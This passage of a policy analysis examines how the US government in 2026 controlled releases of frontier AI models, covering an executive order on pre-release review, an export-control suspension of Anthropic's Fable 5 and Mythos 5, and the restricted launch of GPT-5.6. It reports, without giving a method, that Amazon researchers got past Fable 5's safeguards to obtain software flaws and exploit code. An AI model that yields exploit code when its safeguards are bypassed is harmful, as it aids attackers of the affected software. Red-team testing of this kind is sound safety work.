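The important difference is that the defenders in Commey's model work at a fixed speed however long the window is. If a deadline makes them work faster, a short window is better than Commey's formula suggests. A deadline may well speed up Glasswing's corporate partners, which can move engineers onto patching. It is less likely to speed up a volunteer who already has more reports than time. Because of an "avalanche" of reports, curl's maintainers gave up the private waiting period for low- and medium-severity flaws, and since 26 October they have accepted reports of those flaws only in public.

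Commey recommends tying a public release to milestones, such as tested patches and coverage of open-source software. This protects slow defenders but reduces the pressure on companies that could go faster, since the developer will wait for them. A developer could keep up that pressure by giving each corporate partner a deadline to report what it has fixed, without promising to release the model on that date.

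Disclosing a flaw also does little harm once everyone has installed the patch, but publishing a capable model gives attackers a way to find flaws nobody has reported, including flaws in future software. Even if defenders used a delay to fix every flaw they found, they would therefore be protected only for a while, and they would need continued access to a comparable model to check new code.

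## How the United States government has used its power over releases

In June 2026, the United States government delayed AI models twice. At the start of the month, President Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models. The government then used export-control law against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and two weeks later it asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. No other democratic government has a comparable record of deciding which frontier models people may use, so these events are the best available test of whether public control would be better than leaving the choice to a company.

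### The dispute over military use

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government when these events began. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance within the United States and fully autonomous lethal weapons. It argued that AI was not reliable enough to operate weapons and that no law yet covered the use of AI in mass surveillance. In February the department labelled the company a supply chain risk, which limited how military agencies and defence contractors could use its products, according to Fortune (2026).

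The Pentagon had serious reasons for its original demand. Common Dreams quotes Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, insisting on "full, unrestricted access" for every lawful purpose in defence of the country. Officials feared that the armed forces would come to depend on Claude and that its maker would then block them from using it in an emergency. An elected government can also reasonably object to a contractor deciding which lawful operations the government may carry out.

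But the department could have met both concerns by buying from another company, and it did sign a contract with OpenAI. The label went further, because it discouraged other companies from dealing with Anthropic. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that a federal judge concluded the label was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. Hegseth refused in early June to withdraw the label, and the court fight continued.

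### Executive Order 14409

Mythos Preview started a separate argument inside the administration about whether the government should see powerful models before their release. An early draft of an executive order gave the government 90 days to do so. The Brennan Center reports that Trump rejected the draft because he feared it would stifle innovation. It also reports that David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI adviser in March, dropped his opposition once the period fell to 30 days. Trump signed the order on 2 June.

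*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, requires several agencies under Section 3 to develop classified tests of AI models' cybersecurity capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom officials help to select. The agencies had 60 days to design this voluntary framework.

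Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order's 30-day period comes before release to the trusted partners. Many people took it to mean a review before public release. The order does not define those partners or set a date by which anyone else must get the model. A developer and the government could therefore agree to limit a model to a small group indefinitely, much as Anthropic did in April, but with officials helping to choose the users.

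Section 3(c) disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Just Security notes that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute. The disclaimer applies only to section 3, while section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact and gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls against a model ten days later without formally breaching the order.

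The order also told CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Project Glasswing had mostly left out small defenders like these. According to the Brennan Center, CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials by the time of the order.

### The order of 12 June

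Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to produce code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Its older models stayed on sale.

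The government and Anthropic disagree about what led to this. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports the government's account as given by Sacks. Sacks said that a credible partner of both sides had demonstrated a bypass that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned reluctantly to export controls when Anthropic refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites a further reason that an official gave Axios: the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. In effect, that official wanted a defender-first window for the government.

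Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which exposed minor, known flaws. It argued that if such findings justified a recall, no frontier developer could release a new model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. The company also says that researchers from CAISI, the government's AI testing body, agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong.

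If these tests are right, the bypass gave attackers no ability they didn't already have. Officials could not be sure of that on 12 June, and they could easily have justified a brief pause while they checked. Cutting off Mythos 5 is harder to justify. Its users had passed Anthropic's vetting and were already working without the safeguards that Amazon's researchers had bypassed, so the bypass was no reason to stop them. Some of these users defended hospitals and power companies, and they lost the tool for at least two weeks.

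On 26 June the department approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though the classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company promised officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

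### Whether using a model is an export

The department had sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Such a letter takes effect without public consultation. Officials had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had used export controls to restrict access to a running AI model before.

The export lawyer Loveless presents the case for the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. The argument is that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and that they exist to govern technology like a frontier model with both civilian and military uses.

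It is unclear whether giving a customer abroad access to a model counts as an export, because the customer sends a prompt and receives an answer while the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. The regulations treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department wrote in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, and it has classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law covered it.

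The government could respond that foreign users can distil a model, so access gives the technology away. Or, as Rozenshtein suggests, it could treat some of the model's answers as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build cyberweapons. This second argument would justify blocking those answers. It would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards did not work, and whether they work is the fact in dispute.

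The letter left its legal basis unclear. It cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to every foreign national and did not explain which military-intelligence uses worried the department. It also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which seems a better fit. Rozenshtein, writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter, found the legal basis at least plausible, unlike that of the supply-chain label. The Harvard Law Review, which had read the letter, called the basis "novel and uncertain".

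### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Before Fable 5 returned, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. Neither office invoked a statute, and the agencies had not yet designed the framework that the executive order called for.

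OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June for about 20 companies. It wrote only that it had shared their names with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved each company, and that OpenAI had expected a less strict staggered release. The limit covered all three versions of the model, including the mid-priced Terra, which OpenAI describes as about as capable as GPT-5.5, a model anyone could already buy.

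OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The company went along because it thought this was the surest way to a general release within weeks. The administration cleared the model on 8 July, 12 days after the limited launch. A delay that short probably did little harm, but officials have not published what they tested or found, so outsiders can't tell whether it did any good.

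### How a voluntary scheme became de facto licensing

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that several steps together created a licensing system, though no single one did. On 2 June the president issued an order inviting developers to cooperate. On 12 June the Commerce Department shut off the models of a company that, according to the government, had turned down a request. OpenAI then accepted a limit it openly disliked and waited for permission to lift it. Any developer that had watched both cases would have a strong reason to ask the government before its next release, despite the order's disclaimers.

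Critics on the right reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day GPT-5.6 launched, describes the scheme as involuntary preapproval and objects that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to pass.

OpenAI might have accepted a limited launch in June even without the threat. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had begun previewing GPT-5.6 to officials before they acted against Anthropic, and that it called its own case voluntary. This leaves some doubt about why OpenAI agreed, but the doubt matters less for later releases, since every developer now knows what might follow a refusal.

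The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but declined to publish it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, counted roughly 100 organisations with approved access and found no published criteria for choosing them. She also cites reports that the administration told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments of models. CAISI did publish one in July, jointly with the British AI Security Institute, but it was of a Chinese model, Kimi K3.

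Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that by mid-October outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent. The uncertainty about sharing with foreign governments could affect the British institute, which tested both Mythos Preview and Fable 5. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to publish anything about the framework, and the September accord set no conditions for release in its place.

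Officials have some reason for secrecy. If they published their tests, a developer could train a model to pass them, and an attacker could learn which capabilities worry the government most. But De Mooy points out that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. These thresholds let a developer predict whether the rules applied to it, and she would like AI developers to be able to do the same before they finish training a model.

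### The suspicion of retaliation

The Commerce Department acted against a company that another department was fighting in court, and many people suspected revenge. Hegseth encouraged the suspicion by celebrating the order, writing that "every passing day" showed why the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out of its building. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities.

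There is also evidence that the government was not acting out of revenge. The report came from Amazon, which has billions of dollars invested in Anthropic and so has reason to want it to do well. Officials say they asked for a repair before they ordered anything, and allies of the administration denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. The government restricted OpenAI within two weeks, which Axios took as a sign that it was no longer singling Anthropic out. The department also lifted its controls in under three weeks, although officials who only wanted to punish the company could have prolonged the talks.

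Revenge is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though it may have affected how harshly officials acted. OpenAI negotiated a limited launch in advance, while Anthropic lost, in one evening, a product it had offered to hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI's greater cooperation might explain the difference, as might the fact that Fable 5 was already on sale. A published standard would have let outsiders compare the two cases. It would also have protected officials who acted in good faith by giving them a rule to point to.

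The Center for American Progress worries about worse abuses, in which a president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back one company's model while clearing that of a competitor in which his family had invested. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but the public might not find out about such abuses under a secret framework.

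### Foreign customers and Chinese models

The order made no exception for allies. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes businesses and governments in allied countries losing access without warning or any remedy under their contracts. Companies that used the models in their daily work had to stop in the middle of tasks. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Project Glasswing's foreign members waited longest, because Anthropic was still negotiating to restore Mythos 5 abroad when Fable 5 returned. By the summer, America's allies feared depending on Washington for access, much as the Pentagon had feared in the winter that a supplier it depended on might refuse it service.

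*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that orders like this push customers towards Chinese open-weight models, which Washington cannot switch off. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as available across borders. A Japanese developer, Sakana, promoted a model as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026.

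Graylin and Rosenwasser's evidence is weaker than it first appears. Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 well before 12 June, so the order was not its reason for building the model, though it did give the company a selling point. Much of the growth on OpenRouter probably came before June too, and low prices could explain it. They give no figures for how many foreign customers left American models because of the order.

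Chinese models are also an incomplete substitute in cybersecurity. In the joint British and American test, the best closed models took full control of a browser's JavaScript engine in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Beijing could restrict its companies' future models.

The longer-term danger, that foreign users will prepare alternatives to American models, is more plausible. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI to GPS, the American satellite navigation system, whose civilian signal the United States kept the ability to deny in a crisis. Despite American assurances to allies, Europe spent heavily on its own system. A foreign bank or hospital could respond similarly by keeping an open-weight model ready as a backup to Claude, which Hugging Face now advises for other reasons. If many do so, more of the world's security work will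 run on models that no developer can monitor, which is partly what officials wanted to prevent.

The rule on foreign nationals also affected research inside the company. Rozenshtein points out that it could shut out some of the people needed to fix the problem that had alarmed the government. Graylin and Rosenwasser say such a ban locks most engineers at American developers out of their own companies' best models, because up to 70% of technical staff at the leading companies are foreign-born. That overstates the effect, because the rule does not apply to the many foreign-born engineers who are citizens or permanent residents.

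### Who decided, for what reasons, and with what appeal

Critics asked these questions about Anthropic's decision in April, and the government's answers are mostly no better.

| | Export-control order | GPT-5.6 | August framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The Commerce Department | Two White House offices, with Lutnick also involved | Several agencies; the NSA's director decides which models it covers |
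| Legal basis | Export-control law, with doubts about whether it applies | A request | An executive order |
| Published reasons | None, until Bloomberg obtained the letter | A source's remarks to the press | None; the text is secret |
| Appeal | A licence application, a lawsuit or negotiation | OpenAI could refuse, at its own risk | None known |

The government explained less to the public than Anthropic had. Anthropic had published much of its evidence and named its launch partners. The Commerce Department published nothing about the danger it saw in Fable 5, and even its private letter to Anthropic gave no details.

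Anthropic had little opportunity to appeal, though more than the organisations it had excluded in April. The export-control statute exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary law for challenging federal agencies, which leaves mainly constitutional claims and claims that the department exceeded its powers. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, and courts seldom rule on orders no longer in force. Anthropic got its models back by negotiating with senior officials, which a start-up might have found much harder.

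Public officials have one clear advantage, since voters can eventually remove the people who appoint them, whereas nobody outside Anthropic can vote Amodei out. Several senators have written to the administration asking about the framework, and the new Congress can subpoena it in January. Judged by the standards of accountability that apply to a company, officials have a body to answer to but have not yet had to explain themselves to it.

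### Faults of this process and faults of public control

Most of what went wrong in June came from choices that another administration could make differently. De Mooy, a strong critic of the secrecy, accepts that reviewing such models before release is reasonable in principle, since governments have reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses for decades. She asks what makes a model subject to review, how long the review can last, who gets early access, how a developer can appeal, and what the public will learn. She would also let a developer release its model once the review period ends, unless officials invoked a specific legal power and gave their reasons. The administration could answer her questions and accept that deadline without giving up any ability to stop a dangerous model, and the better-designed approval schemes already proposed include several of these protections.

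Officials also lacked a moderate response. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, says the United States has neither a trusted process for evaluating these risks nor proportionate remedies for them. In June, a proportionate remedy might have been an order to block the reported technique within a few days, while Fable 5 sent more requests to its weaker substitute. Under such an order, foreign customers and American hospitals would have kept their access.

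The events of June weaken the common objection that governments are too slow to control AI releases. The Commerce Department acted three days after Fable 5's release, and the administration cleared GPT-5.6 in less than two weeks. The government moved this fast partly because it skipped the steps that would have made its decisions easier to trust, and no American agency has yet shown that it can be both quick and fair. China has required companies to pass a security assessment before they launch a public AI service, and Graylin and Rosenwasser count more than 700 models that had completed the filing by the end of 2025. Review can therefore coexist with a fast-moving industry, though Chinese companies have little protection against arbitrary decisions.

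Better procedures wouldn't fix every fault. Any government will have secrets about cyberattacks that it can't publish, so the public will sometimes have to rely on a judge or a congressional committee to examine its reasons. Even a fair American procedure would also give other countries no say, which is Bengio's objection.

The most serious objection is that politicians will misuse the power. In May, before any of this happened, the James Madison Institute warned that a regulatory choke point would "inevitably become a tool of political power", however good its designers' intentions. Later events give that warning some support. But the Commerce Department relied on an export-control law from 2018, and Congress had never given it the power to license AI models. Companies were therefore subject to government control even without a licensing law, and officials improvised with a law written for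 other purposes, under which Anthropic had few rights.

A new statute would help only if it also limited the government's existing powers. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and access to the courts whenever the government restricts a model under any law, and perhaps a power for Congress to overrule the decision. Without a rule that broad, an administration that found the new procedure inconvenient could send another export-control letter instead.
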